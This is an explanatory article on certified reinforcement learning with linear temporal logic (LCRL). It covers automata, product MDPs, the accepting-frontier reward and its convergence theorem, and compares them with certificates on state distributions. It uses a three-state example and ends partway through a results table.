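# Certified reinforcement learning with temporal logic, compared with certificates on state distributions

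## Background: decision processes, temporal logic and the meaning of "certified"

In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a number called a reward after each one, and adjusts its behaviour to make the total reward as large as possible. A person usually writes the reward by hand, but for a task with several stages or standing prohibitions this takes tedious tuning, and the resulting behaviour can be brittle. In certified reinforcement learning with temporal logic, the user instead states the task as a formula in a logic about time, and an algorithm derives the reward from the formula. *Certified Reinforcement Learning with Logic Guidance* (Hasanbeig, Kroening and Abate, 2023) describes one such method, logically constrained reinforcement learning (LCRL), for environments whose behaviour is unknown at the start.

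A second group of researchers also speaks of certified policies but works on a different problem. In *Certified Policy Verification and Synthesis for MDPs under Distributional Reach-avoidance Properties*, Akshay, Chatterjee and colleagues (2024) assume a fully known environment and follow how a policy moves a whole population, such as a swarm of robots, across the possible states. They prove statements about the proportion of the population in each state. The two lines of work use nearly the same mathematical model but mean different things by "certified".

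### Decision processes and a three-state example

Both papers use the Markov decision process (MDP) as their model. An MDP consists of a set of states, a set of actions, and the probabilities of the next state for each state and each action available there. These probabilities depend only on the current state and action. Hasanbeig and colleagues allow continuous states and actions, such as positions in space, with finite MDPs as a special case, while Akshay and colleagues consider only finite sets of states and actions.

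A small MDP illustrates most of the ideas. Its states are a start, a goal and a hazard. The agent chooses between a "fast" and a "slow" action at the start, and has no choice in the other states.

| State | Action | Next: start | Next: goal | Next: hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| start | fast | 0.45 | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| start | slow | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 |
| hazard | (only one) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| goal | (only one) | 0 | 1 | 0 |

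The system should avoid the hazard, but if it enters, it moves to the goal at the next step. Once it reaches the goal, it stays there forever.

A policy, also called a strategy, scheduler or controller, is a rule that gives the probability of each action. In general, the rule may use the whole history. For example, "try fast once, and if that leaves the system at the start, use slow from then on" uses the history because the choice at the start depends on whether fast has already been tried. A memoryless policy, such as "always fast", "always slow" or "toss a fair coin each time", uses only the current state.

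Choosing a memoryless policy removes the decisions from the model and leaves a Markov chain, a system that moves by chance alone. Under "always fast", the chain moves from the start with the probabilities in the first row of the table. Under the coin toss, its probabilities are the average of the first two rows, so from the start it moves to the goal with probability 0.35, stays put with probability 0.625 and moves to the hazard with probability 0.025. A run, also called a path or a trace, is an infinite sequence of states that the system passes through. Two examples are "start, start, goal, goal, goal, …" and "start, hazard, goal, goal, …".

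### Learning when nobody knows the probabilities

Someone who has the table can compute a good policy from it, but reinforcement learning is used when the table is missing. Hasanbeig and colleagues assume that the learner has no prior knowledge of the transition probabilities. The learner can take an action, observe the next state and its labels (such as "safe" or "goal"), and restart from the beginning. It aims to find a policy with the highest expected return, where the return is the sum r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … of the rewards along a run. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

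*Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) divides learning algorithms into two broad families. A model-based algorithm first estimates the transition probabilities from data and then plans as if the estimates were exact. A model-free algorithm directly learns what return to expect from each action in each state. The standard example is Q-learning, which keeps an estimate of this return for each pair of state and action. After every step, it moves the estimate for the pair just visited towards the reward just received plus the discounted estimate for the best action in the next state.

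LCRL is model-free by design. Hasanbeig, Abate and Kroening (2019), in an earlier version of their paper with the same title, argue that learning the policy directly drastically speeds up convergence in their experiments, compared with learning a model first. The general theory favors model-based algorithms. Chen and colleagues report that these algorithms reach the best possible sample efficiency in all the main ways of collecting data, though they need more memory and computation, while standard variants of Q-learning fall short of it in some regimes. Both findings can be true because the first concerns particular benchmarks and the second concerns the worst case over all finite MDPs. Still, they give reason not to assume that model-free methods need less data.

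### Linear temporal logic

Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a formal language for requirements on single runs. Its atoms are the labels that a state can carry, and its formulas grow by the following rule, in which α stands for any label:

φ ::= true | α | φ ∧ φ | ¬φ | ○φ | φ U φ

The signs ∧ and ¬ mean "and" and "not". The formula ○φ, read "next φ", holds on a run if φ holds on the part of the run that begins one step later. The formula φ₁ U φ₂, read "φ₁ until φ₂", holds on a run if φ₂ is true at some position and φ₁ is true at every earlier position. A run on which φ₁ holds forever but φ₂ never becomes true therefore violates the formula.

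Two abbreviations build on the "until" operator U. "Eventually φ", written ◇φ, stands for true U φ and means that φ comes true at some finite point. "Always φ", written □φ, stands for ¬◇¬φ and means that φ never fails. Combining the two gives requirements that are awkward to express by hand as a reward. □◇φ requires φ to hold again and again forever, and ◇□φ requires φ to hold permanently from some point on. *LCRL* (Hasanbeig, Kroening and Abate, 2022), the paper on the software tool, uses (◇□goal1 ∨ ◇□goal2) ∧ □¬unsafe for "settle for good in one of two goal regions and never enter an unsafe one" (∨ is "or"). In one of its tasks, set in a Minecraft-like world, an agent has to collect wood, then grass, then iron, and then go to a crafting table. The formula for this task nests four "eventually" operators.

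A run either satisfies a formula or does not. A policy makes some runs more likely than others, so the probability that a run satisfies the formula depends on the policy. LCRL looks for a policy that maximizes this probability, using an automaton that reads the labels and triggers the rewards. In the 2019 version, Hasanbeig and colleagues say that a policy satisfies the formula if this probability is above zero, which is a much weaker condition than most readers would expect.

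### Two requirements on the same system

The first requirement for the three-state example is that a run reaches the goal without ever entering the hazard. In LTL this is ¬hazard U goal. The formula doesn't need to exclude the hazard after the goal, because the system never leaves the goal. Under "always fast", each step from the start reaches the goal with probability 0.5, enters the hazard with probability 0.05, and otherwise stays at the start, so the requirement holds with probability 0.5/0.55 = 10/11, or about 0.91. Trying fast once and then switching to slow gives 0.95. "Always slow" gives 1, because the only run that violates the formula, the one that stays at the start forever, has probability zero.

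The second requirement is about proportions across a very large number of copies of the system, all beginning at the start and following the same policy. At some step at least 90% of the probability mass must be on the goal, and at every earlier step at most 10% may be on the hazard. The thresholds follow the motivating example of Akshay and colleagues, a robot swarm of which at least 90% must eventually reach a target, while less than 10% may be stuck in an obstacle at any step on the way. A policy and a starting distribution determine the whole sequence of distributions, so whether the policy meets the requirement does not depend on chance.

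This second kind of property is called "distributional", a word that has several meanings. Here, the distribution is over states and gives the probability of being at the start, at the goal or in the hazard at each time step. After one step of "fast", these probabilities are 0.45, 0.5 and 0.05. Akshay, Neysari and Žikelić (2025), in *Omega-regular Verification and Control for Distributional Specifications in MDPs*, distinguish properties of this sequence of distributions from path properties, which concern random runs. In the distributional view, an MDP under a policy acts as a distribution transformer, turning each distribution into the next.

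Distributional reinforcement learning concerns the distribution of returns rather than the distribution of states. In *A Distributional Perspective on Reinforcement Learning*, Bellemare, Dabney and Munos (2017) argued that a learner should model the full distribution of its random return and not only the average. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the usual motivation, that two actions can have the same expected return and very different risks. If every step in the three-state example had a reward of −1, this approach would model how the total reward varies from run to run, but it would not track the probability of being in the hazard state at step three.

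Distribution shift is a different concept from the state distributions discussed here. In *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026) find that researchers use the term inconsistently. They propose to define it as a mismatch between the interaction data before and after some part of the set-up changes. For example, it would be a distribution shift if the floor became slippery after training and "fast" then hit the hazard with probability 0.1 instead of 0.05.

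### Three things called "certified"

The main guarantee in the 2023 paper by Hasanbeig and colleagues is a theorem about the learning method. For some discount factor close enough to 1, a policy that maximises the expected return from their automatically derived reward also maximises the probability of satisfying the formula. Q-learning converges to the optimal policy on a finite MDP if it tries every action in every state infinitely often and its step sizes meet the standard conditions. Under these conditions, learning therefore converges to a policy that maximises the probability of satisfying the formula, which in the three-state example is "always slow".

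This implies nothing about the policy that the program holds after ten thousand steps. In the tool paper, whose title also includes "certified policy synthesis", Hasanbeig and colleagues point out that a finite MDP has only finitely many deterministic memoryless policies, so learning reaches an optimal one after finitely many steps. That is correct, but the number of steps depends on the unknown probabilities and on chance, and a user cannot tell when learning has reached it. When neural networks replace the table, Hasanbeig and colleagues claim the guarantee only in the limit of unlimited data. The tool outputs a saved model and the results of test simulations.

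An asymptotic guarantee doesn't specify how much data is needed, and the usual remedy is a probably approximately correct (PAC) guarantee. As Steier (2026) states it in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, after a specified number of episodes, the policy's value is within ε of the optimum with probability at least 1 − δ, where ε and δ are adjustable. This is still a statement about the algorithm, made before anyone has seen the data.

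A different use of the word appears in the 2019 version of the LCRL paper. There the "certificate" is a number, the probability that the policy satisfies the formula, and the program computes it alongside the learning when the state space is finite. It counts how often each action in each state led to each next state, and divides by the number of tries. It then feeds these ratios into a recursion in which the satisfaction probability of a state is that of its successors, averaged with the estimated transition probabilities, under the best available action. (A table of estimated transition probabilities is a model, so this part of an otherwise model-free method is model-based.)

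The estimate is only as accurate as the counts used to compute it. Suppose "fast" were the only action, and forty tries from the start had led to the goal 20 times, back to the start 16 times and to the hazard 4 times. The estimate would be about 20/24, or 0.83, when the true value is 0.91. About one in seven batches of forty tries would include four or more hazards. Hasanbeig and colleagues prove that the estimate converges to the true value, but they do not bound its error at a given point in learning. The 2023 paper instead derives the maximum probability by rescaling the value of the optimal policy, and this result is also exact only once learning has converged.

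An estimate can come with an error bound. *Policy Certificates* (Dann, Li and colleagues, 2018) proposes that before each episode, a learning algorithm should output bounds on the return of the policy it is about to run and on that policy's distance from the optimum, so that a person can step in if the bounds are not good enough. Steier recommends deploying a policy only once the bound on its distance from the optimum has fallen below a chosen tolerance. These certificates concern rewards rather than logical formulas, but unlike a limit theorem, they apply to the current policy.

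Akshay and colleagues define a certified policy as a pair (π, C), where π is the policy and C is a certificate that someone else can use to check that the policy meets the requirement. A certificate in this sense is neither a theorem about an algorithm nor an estimate. The idea is older than its use on MDPs. In *Fixed Point Certificates for Reachability and Expected Rewards in MDPs*, Chatterjee, Quatmann and colleagues (2025) explain that certificates are useful even to people who already have good verification software, because such software has bugs, unsound shortcuts, rounding errors and faulty libraries. These faults matter less when there is a short proof that a much simpler program can check, since the check does not depend on how the proof was produced.

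In the three-state example, the claim is that, with probability 1, a run under "always slow" reaches the goal without entering the hazard. The witness is the set {start, goal} together with the number 0.2, which is small enough to check by eye. The checker can see from the table that "slow" leads from the start only to the start or the goal, and that the goal leads only to itself, so no run leaves the set or enters the hazard. Each step from the start reaches the goal with probability at least 0.2, so the probability of still being at the start after n steps is at most 0.8ⁿ, which shrinks to zero. This proves the claim whether "always slow" came from a learning program, a solver or a guess.

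However, the checker needed the table of probabilities. LCRL works without being given the environment's probabilities, but this witness has no meaning without them. If the real system enters the hazard once in every hundred uses of "slow", the proof is wrong about that system, even though it is still correct about the table.

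## How a formula becomes a reward

LCRL does not need the table of probabilities because everything it adds to ordinary reinforcement learning comes from the formula. A translation program turns the formula into an automaton, a small machine that reads the labels of the states the agent passes through. The learner tracks the automaton's state alongside the environment's, and the agent gets a reward each time the automaton enters an accepting state that is still due for a visit. Any standard learning algorithm can then maximise the reward. The definitions below come from the 2023 journal paper by Hasanbeig and colleagues, except where an earlier version is named.

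### The automaton and its guesses

A generalised Büchi automaton has a finite set of states Q, an initial state q₀, a transition relation and several accepting sets of states F₁, F₂, …. At each step it reads the labels that currently hold and follows a matching transition. It accepts an infinite sequence of labels if it can read the sequence while visiting every accepting set infinitely often. For the task "visit A again and again, and B again and again", one accepting set can record visits to A and the other visits to B.

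LCRL uses a restricted kind of automaton, the limit-deterministic generalised Büchi automaton (LDGBA). Its states are divided into an initial part and an accepting part. All accepting states lie in the accepting part, where the labels always determine the next state and which no transition leaves. The ε-transitions, which read no label, lead from the initial part to the accepting part. In the construction that Hasanbeig and colleagues use, the labels also determine every move inside the initial part, so only the ε-transitions involve a choice.

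Their example is the formula a ∧ ○(◇□a ∨ ◇□b), which means "a holds now, and from the next step on, either a or b eventually holds forever". The automaton has four states:

| State | Part | Transitions |
|---|---|---|
| q₀ | initial | to q₁ on reading a |
| q₁ | initial | stays on any label; ε-transitions to q₂ and q₃ |
| q₂ (accepting) | accepting | stays on reading a |
| q₃ (accepting) | accepting | stays on reading b |

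The automaton fails if it reads a label that has no transition in the table. In the software tool, Hasanbeig and colleagues then send it to a sink state numbered −1, from which it can never accept. On the sequence a, b, a, b, b, b, … the automaton moves to q₁, waits there until the last a has passed, then jumps to q₃ and stays there.

The jump to q₃ is a guess that b will hold from now on. In LCRL the agent makes this guess, because each ε-transition becomes an extra action that changes the automaton's state and leaves the environment's state unchanged. Suppose the agent is equally likely to land in a region where only a ever holds or in one where only b ever holds. An agent that had to guess beforehand would be right half the time, but the LCRL agent can wait at q₁ until it sees where it has landed and then guess correctly. After a wrong guess, the automaton fails and the learning episode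 ends.

Some guessing is unavoidable with this type of acceptance, since no deterministic Büchi automaton can express ◇□a. But unrestricted guessing does not work either. As Hahn, Perez and colleagues (2018), in *Omega-Regular Objectives in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, explain, a general non-deterministic automaton may require a choice whose correctness depends on future events, and a policy knows only the past. Limit-deterministic automata avoid this if the translation is a suitable one. (Hasanbeig and colleagues warn that some translations produce limit-deterministic automata that give wrong probabilities on MDPs.)

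The older alternative is the deterministic Rabin automaton, which can express every LTL formula even though its current state and input always determine its next state. Its acceptance condition is a list of pairs of sets of states. A run is accepted if, for at least one pair, it visits one set infinitely often and the other only finitely often. Sadigh and colleagues derived a separate reward function from each pair, with a penalty for visiting the second set. Hahn and colleagues show that this method can fail to find the best policy.

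### Why the size of the automaton matters

Rabin automata can also be larger. In the fragment LTL\GU, where no "until" appears inside an "always", a formula with n temporal operators has an LDGBA with 2^O(n) states, but an equivalent deterministic Rabin automaton can need a number doubly exponential in n. (The fragment treats "eventually" as a separate operator, so it includes □◇φ.) For LTL as a whole, the worst case is doubly exponential for both types.

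The automaton's size matters because the learner has to keep trying every action in every combination of environment state and automaton state. Hasanbeig and colleagues give the example of a 5-by-5 grid on which a robot must keep visiting regions A and B and never enter C. The Rabin automaton in the earlier work has 6 states, which gives 150 combinations, while their LDGBA has 3, which gives 75.

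### The product MDP

The product MDP has states (s, q), where s is an environment state and q is an automaton state. An ordinary action changes s according to the environment's transition probabilities, and the labels then determine the new q. An ε-action changes only q.

In the three-state example, the formula ¬hazard U goal needs an automaton with three states, "waiting", "done" and "failed", and no guesses. It begins in "waiting", moves to "done" on reading goal or to "failed" on reading hazard, and then stays there. "Done" is the only accepting state. In the product, "fast" leads from (start, waiting) back to itself with probability 0.45, to (goal, done) with probability 0.5 and to (hazard, failed) with probability 0.05. From (hazard, failed) the system moves to (goal, failed).

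The goal now appears twice, so the reward there can depend on whether the agent came through the hazard. The environment's state does not contain this information, so without the product, a reward based on the formula would depend on the history. Q-learning and related methods assume that the current state and action are enough to predict rewards. This holds in the product because the pair records the relevant part of the history. The task is now Markovian, meaning that the past matters only through the present state.

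The same step gives the policy a memory. For the task ◇(a ∧ ◇(b ∧ ◇c)), "visit a, then b, then c", a robot in the same corridor should turn towards a, b or c depending on which of them it has already visited in order. No memoryless policy on the environment can do this, but one on the product can because the product state includes q. In the original environment, that policy needs finite memory to keep track of q.

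The learner stores the current automaton state and updates it from the labels it observes, so nobody has to build the product or supply transition probabilities or a list of states.

In the 2023 paper, the definition of the product updates q with the label of the state the agent enters, but the worked example seems to use the label of the state it leaves, which can confuse an implementer. In the example, the system moves from (s₀, q₀) to (s₁, q₁), although s₁ has only the label b and the automaton needs an a to leave q₀. Under the written definition, the automaton would never read the first state's label and would check a formula that begins with "a holds now" one step late. Hahn and colleagues use the label of the state the agent leaves, which matches the meaning of LTL. For ¬hazard U goal, both conventions give the same probabilities because the start state has neither label.

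### The accepting frontier and the reward rule

A run satisfies the formula if it visits every accepting set infinitely often. A reward for each visit to any accepting state would not express this, because the agent could stay in one accepting set forever and collect rewards without end. LCRL therefore keeps a list of the accepting sets that are still due, called the accepting frontier and written 𝔸. At first it contains all of them. When the automaton enters a new state q′, the following happens:

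1. If q′ belongs to a set in 𝔸, the agent gets a positive reward rₚ. Otherwise it gets 0.
2. The sets that contain q′ leave the frontier.
3. If the set just visited was the only one left, the frontier starts again with all the accepting sets except that one.

The software tool's documentation gives an example with the accepting sets {3, 4} and {5, 6}. If the automaton visits the states 3, 4, 5, 4, 3, 6, the agent gets a reward for the first 3, the 5, the second 4 and the 6. The first 4 and the second 3 earn nothing because, in both cases, the next reward requires a state from {5, 6}. An agent that never reaches {5, 6} can get only one reward, however long it runs.

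When an automaton has only one accepting set, removing that set from the frontier would leave nothing to visit. The definition therefore makes an exception and keeps the set, so every visit brings a reward. In the three-state example, an agent in (goal, done) gets rₚ at every step.

When a neural network replaces the table of values, Hasanbeig and colleagues add a small random number to each reward. They do this to break symmetries between the network's weights, which could otherwise stop it from learning.

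For a task such as "a, then b, then c", the only accepting state comes after c, so the agent gets no reward for reaching a or b. The automaton still helps by separating the three stages, but the agent must complete the whole sequence by exploration before it gets its first reward.

### A discount that counts rewards instead of steps

An ordinary discount factor shrinks rewards with every time step. This suits logical tasks poorly, because a run counts as a success however slowly it makes progress. In an example from Hahn and colleagues, one policy is certain to make accepting progress every ten steps, while another has a 0.5 probability of making progress at every step and otherwise never succeeds. The first policy is better, but with a reward of 1 for each piece of progress and a discount factor of 0.9, its return is about 0.6 and the second policy's is 5.

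Hasanbeig and colleagues instead let the discount depend on what happens. It equals a constant η, slightly below 1, at a step with a positive reward, and it equals 1 at every other step. Waiting then costs nothing. The first reward on a run counts in full, the next one counts η times as much, the one after that η² times as much, and so on. A run with infinitely many rewards has the return

rₚ(1 + η + η² + …) = rₚ/(1 − η),

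whatever the gaps between the rewards. A run with exactly J rewards has the return rₚ(1 − η^J)/(1 − η). For rₚ = 1 and η = 0.99, the policies in the example of Hahn and colleagues have returns of 100 for the reliable one and 50 for the other, if its failing runs make no progress at all.

(The formula for the return in the 2023 paper uses, as the exponent of the discount, the number of rewards received at the current state. Taken literally, a run that alternates between two rewarded states would then have twice the return it should. The proofs use the total number of rewards so far, and so does the update rule of Q-learning, which multiplies the discounts along the run.)

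The three-state example shows how the pieces fit together. Take rₚ = 1 and η = 0.99 again. Once the system is in (goal, done), the agent gets a reward at every step, so this state is worth 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100, and the transition into it is worth 1 + 0.99 × 100 = 100 as well. Every state with "failed" is worth 0. If V is the value of (start, waiting), then:

- Under "always fast", V = 0.5 × 100 + 0.45 × V + 0.05 × 0, so V = 50/0.55, or about 90.9.
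- Under "always slow", V = 0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × V, so V = 20/0.2 = 100.

Multiplying these values by 1 − η = 0.01 gives 10/11 and 1, the probabilities that a run satisfies the formula. Q-learning would converge to slightly different values, because it assumes the best possible behaviour after the first action. Those values are 100 for "slow" and 0.5 × 100 + 0.45 × 100 = 95 for "fast", where 95 is the value of trying "fast" once and then switching to "slow". The learner therefore chooses "slow".

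### The main theorem and its proof

LCRL's guarantee comes from Theorem 1 of the 2023 paper, which extends this link to every LTL formula. For some η close enough to 1, a memoryless policy that has the highest expected return on the product MDP also has the highest probability of satisfying the formula.

The proof uses the fact that a run under a memoryless policy on a finite product will, with probability 1, enter a group of states that it never leaves and visit every state in the group infinitely often. Such a group is called a recurrent class. If the class contains a state from every accepting set, the run satisfies the formula. The frontier then empties and refills forever, and the run has the return rₚ/(1 − η).

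If the class misses at least one accepting set, the run violates the formula. The missing set stays in the frontier and blocks the restart, so after a few more rewards there are no others. The run collects some finite number J of rewards in total. Putting both cases together, the expected return of a policy is

rₚ/(1 − η) × [P + the average of (1 − η^J) over the violating runs, weighted by their probability],

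where P is the probability of satisfying the formula. As η approaches 1, η^J also approaches 1 for every finite J, so the second term in the brackets vanishes. The ratio between the returns of two policies then approaches the ratio between their satisfaction probabilities. If a policy with the highest return had a lower satisfaction probability than some other policy, the other policy would have the higher return for η close enough to 1, which is a contradiction. A finite product has only finitely many deterministic memoryless policies, so one value of η works for all of these comparisons. Hasanbeig and colleagues state the theorem for continuous environments too, where this last step is not available and the division into recurrent classes needs further assumptions.

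Corollary 1 turns the formula around and reads the probability off the value of the optimal policy:

maximum probability of satisfaction = (1 − η)/rₚ × value.

In the three-state example this is exact for any η, because no violating run collects a reward. In general it overestimates. With η = 0.99, a run that collects ten rewards before it fails for good counts as 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or almost a tenth, of a success. How close to 1 the discount must be depends on the environment's probabilities, which the learner does not know.

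Another corollary says that if no policy can satisfy the formula, LCRL converges to a policy that is "closest" to satisfying it, meaning that its runs visit the largest number of different accepting sets. This treats all accepting sets as equally important, and it doesn't ensure that the agent keeps visiting the sets it can reach. If the task is to keep visiting A and B, and B is out of reach, the agent gets one reward for its first visit to A and none for returning, so it has no incentive to keep visiting A.

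### Does the frontier depend on the past?

The theorem is about memoryless policies on pairs (s, q), but the reward also depends on the frontier, which is not part of the pair. If the same pair can occur with different frontiers, the reward depends on history again, which the product was meant to prevent. Hasanbeig and colleagues address this in Proposition 1, where they state that the frontier depends only on the current automaton state.

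For an automaton with a single accepting set this is true, because the frontier never changes. It fails for a simple automaton with two. Cai, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning Based Temporal Logic Control with Maximum Probabilistic Satisfaction*, consider the formula □◇r₁ ∧ □◇r₂, "visit r₁ again and again, and r₂ again and again". Their automaton has a non-accepting state q₀ and the accepting sets F₁ = {q₁} and F₂ = {q₂}. It is in q₁ after r₁, in q₂ after r₂, and otherwise in q₀. Applying the frontier rule to a few short histories gives different results for the same state:

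| Automaton states so far | Current state | Frontier |
|---|---|---|
| q₀ | q₀ | {F₁, F₂} |
| q₀, q₁, q₀ | q₀ | {F₂} |
| q₀, q₂, q₀ | q₀ | {F₁} |
| q₀, q₁, q₀, q₂, q₀ | q₀ | {F₁} |

The proof of Proposition 1 makes a mistake in ordering the "always" parts of the formula. It lists nested parts before the parts that contain them, then argues that the sets must leave the frontier in this order, since otherwise a later part would have to be nested inside an earlier one. But neither □◇r₁ nor □◇r₂ contains the other, and the automaton allows the agent to visit r₁ and r₂ in either order.

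In the environment that Cai and colleagues use, the agent starts at a state s₀ between r₁ and r₂ and returns to s₀ after each trip to one of them. To satisfy the formula, it has to alternate between the two. A deterministic memoryless policy on the plain product always chooses the same action in (s₀, q₀), so it visits only r₁ or only r₂, collects one reward and satisfies the formula with probability 0. A policy with one bit of memory can satisfy it with probability 1. A finite MDP whose rewards depend only on states and actions always has an optimal policy that is deterministic and memoryless. No such policy is optimal here, which confirms that the reward is not a function of the product state.

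Hasanbeig and colleagues have a partial defence. They allow what they call semi-deterministic policies, which choose at random among actions of equal value. An agent that tosses a fair coin at s₀ visits both r₁ and r₂ infinitely often with probability 1. Cai and colleagues accept that this can work when the learner stores its values in a table. But it relies on the learned values being exactly equal, and many deep learning methods for continuous actions output one action for each state. The method that Hasanbeig and colleagues use for continuous actions is of this kind, and one of their own tasks has the same shape. A cart must keep moving between a yellow and a green region while it balances a pole. (The cart's velocity may supply some of the missing memory, because a policy can tell from it which region the cart is coming from.)

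### The repair: storing the frontier in the state

Making the frontier part of the state fixes this. Cai and colleagues did so in 2020, and *Modular Deep Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Motion Planning with Temporal Logic* (Cai, Hasanbeig and colleagues, 2021) extended the method to continuous states and actions. Hasanbeig and Abate, two of the inventors of LCRL, co-wrote the 2021 paper. In that paper, each product state is a triple (s, q, T), where T is the set of accepting sets that are still due. The learner can encode T as a string of bits, one for each accepting set.

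In the example with r₁ and r₂, the pair (s₀, q₀) splits into three states, one for each frontier in the table. A deterministic policy can now go to r₁ if F₁ is due and to r₂ otherwise, which makes the agent alternate forever. Cai and colleagues also prove in the 2020 paper that the enlarged automaton accepts the same label sequences as the original, so the fix does not change the task.

Under any policy, each recurrent class of the enlarged product contains rewarded states for either all of the accepting sets or none, which the plain product does not guarantee. A run cannot keep collecting rewards from only some of the sets, because a set that has left T brings no further reward until the run has visited the others.

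The frontier T can take at most 2^f values, where f is the number of accepting sets, so adding it to the product multiplies the number of states by at most that factor. In the construction that LCRL uses, each accepting set belongs to one "always" part of the formula, so f is no larger than n, and the bound of 2^O(n) for the LTL\GU fragment still holds. The proof of Theorem 1 also holds for the triples, at least in finite environments, because the reward now depends only on the state and the transition. The policy that the theorem describes has to remember T as well as q.

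The update formula for T in both papers restarts the frontier one visit too late. After the last due set is removed from T, T stays empty until the agent next enters an accepting state, and that visit triggers the restart without earning a reward. In the alternating example, visits to r₁ would earn a reward only in the first round, and the run would fail the enlarged automaton's acceptance condition although it satisfies the temporal logic formula. The text of the 2020 paper instead describes an immediate restart, as in LCRL, which avoids the problem.

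The other detail is the discount. Suppose that only F₂ is due and the agent is at s₀. With LCRL's discount, a trip to r₂ is worth 1 + 0.99 × 100 = 100. A pointless trip to r₁ is also worth 100, because it brings no reward, is not discounted, and leads back to a state worth 100. A learner that always breaks this tie in favour of r₁ would never return to r₂, even though T is in the state. Cai and colleagues use a reward scheme that also discounts steps without a reward, by a factor slightly below 1 (0.9999 in the 2021 algorithm). Every detour then slightly reduces the value, so the trip to r₂ is strictly better.

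Other papers from the same group repeat both the objection and the repair. *Reinforcement Learning Based Temporal Logic Control with Soft Constraints* (Cai, Xiao and Kan, 2021) applies the repair to tasks that may be partly infeasible, and *Safety-Critical Learning of Robot Control with Temporal Logic Specifications* (Cai and Vasile, 2021) applies it to safe robot control. The 2023 journal paper lists the 2021 paper with Hasanbeig and Abate among the work it builds on, but keeps the pairs (s, q) and Proposition 1.

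### How the method changed from 2018 to 2023

The first version appeared in *Logically-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Hasanbeig, Abate and Kroening, January 2018), which already combined the limit-deterministic automaton, the product and the frontier, and presented the result as the first model-free algorithm for LTL tasks. But the frontier was a single pool of states instead of a list of sets. When the automaton entered an accepting set, all the states of that set left the pool, and the pool refilled only if it was equal to the set just visited. If two accepting sets share a state, the pool may never refill. With F₁ = {x, y} and F₂ = {y, z}, a visit to x leaves only z in the pool, and a visit to z then empties it permanently.

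The 2018 version also used an ordinary discount on every step, and its theorems are false because they place no condition on the size of the discount. In the three-state example with a discount factor of 0.9 and a single reward of 1 for reaching the goal safely, "always fast" has a return of 0.84 and "always slow" has a return of 0.71, although "always slow" is more likely to satisfy the formula.

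In the 2019 preprint of their journal paper, which they later revised, Hasanbeig and colleagues turned the frontier into a list of sets and introduced the reward-dependent discount as one option. Their proof that the best policy maximises the satisfaction probability assumed that the return equals this probability times a factor that is the same for all policies. With an ordinary discount, the factor depends on how quickly a policy succeeds. In the example, it is 0.71 for "always slow" and 0.92 for "always fast". Like the 2018 version, the preprint also lacked the exception for a single accepting set. Taken literally, its rule leaves the frontier empty after the first visit, so a task as simple as □◇a would bring only one reward.

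The 2023 paper added the exception, replaced the proof with the argument about η approaching 1, and replaced the separate estimate from transition counts with Corollary 1. The journal paper still calls the special discount "a possible tuning strategy", but the new proof and Corollary 1 both depend on it.

*Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) still uses the frontier rule for accepting sets. It adds a second list, which holds the non-accepting automaton states that the agent has not yet visited in the current round. The agent also gets a reward for reaching these states, which helps with long sequences such as "a, then b, then c". Each state leaves the list after its first visit, so the agent cannot collect rewards by moving back and forth between two of them.

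## Learning algorithms and measured results

LCRL works with any standard learning algorithm. In the 2023 journal paper, Hasanbeig and colleagues use a table of values for finite environments, neural networks for continuous states, and an actor-critic method for continuous actions. Theorem 1 describes the policy with the highest return, so it is only useful if the learner finds that policy, and only the table-based method is proven to find it.

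### Q-learning with a table

Logically constrained Q-learning is ordinary Q-learning on the product MDP. Every episode begins in the initial product state. At each step, the learner usually takes the action with the highest value but occasionally takes a random one.

An episode ends at a step limit or when the automaton enters a non-accepting sink component. This is a group of automaton states that the automaton cannot leave and that lacks a state from at least one accepting set. From there the formula can no longer come true, so more steps would only waste time. In the three-state example, the episode ends as soon as the agent enters the hazard. (The formal definition omits the condition that the automaton cannot leave. Taken literally, it would include the state "waiting", and every episode would end before its first step.)

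The convergence proof for Q-learning requires a learning rate that shrinks towards zero, though not too fast. The published settings do not seem to meet this condition. Hasanbeig and colleagues list a learning rate of 0.9 for every experiment that stores its values in a table, and their algorithm takes the rate as a fixed input. At that rate, each update replaces 90% of the old estimate with the latest outcome. In the three-state example, a single trip into the hazard would cut the value of "fast" from 95 to 9.5. A fixed rate of 0.9 does no harm when each action has only one possible outcome, but in a slippery environment the values keep fluctuating.

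### Neural networks, one for each automaton state

Logically constrained neural fitted Q-iteration uses neural networks to estimate the value of an action in any state, because a table cannot list every position of a robot in continuous space. The agent first explores and stores its experience. The algorithm then trains the networks repeatedly on all of this experience, reducing the squared difference between each estimate and its target, which is the reward plus the discounted value of the best next action.

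Each automaton state has its own small network. Hasanbeig and colleagues also tried a single network with the automaton state as an extra input, but it performed poorly. They suggest that the encoding made the network treat some automaton states as more alike than others. Training starts with the networks for the accepting states and works backwards, so that value spreads from the end of the task to its beginning.

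During exploration, the agent restarts whenever it receives a positive reward. This suits a mission that ends when the rover reaches its target, but for a patrol between two regions, the stored experience would contain nothing about what happens after the first reward.

Fitted Q-iteration still has to compare all available actions, which is impossible when an action is a real number such as a steering angle. For these tasks, Hasanbeig and colleagues use deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG). An actor network outputs an action, and a critic network estimates its return. Training adjusts the actor to raise the critic's estimate. Each automaton state again has its own actor, critic and store of experience, and slowly updated copies of both networks keep the training targets stable.

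None of the neural versions has a guarantee for the policy it learns. Hasanbeig and colleagues note that convergence results for such methods are not well developed, and treat the size of the error as outside the scope of their work.

### What the experiments measured

The journal paper reports 29 experiments, all run on a desktop computer with 20 GB of memory. The code is public as a Python package. The table below shows a selection of the results. "Estimate" is the satisfaction probability that the learner derives from its own values, averaged over ten training runs. "True maximum" comes from the model checker PRISM, which computes the probability from the full transition table. The Rabin column shows how many episodes the same learner needed with a deterministic Rabin automaton.

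| Task | Environment states | Automaton states | Episodes | Episodes with Rabin | Estimate | True maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patrol A and B, avoid C | 25 | 3 | 500 | 1,000 | 0.994 | 1 |
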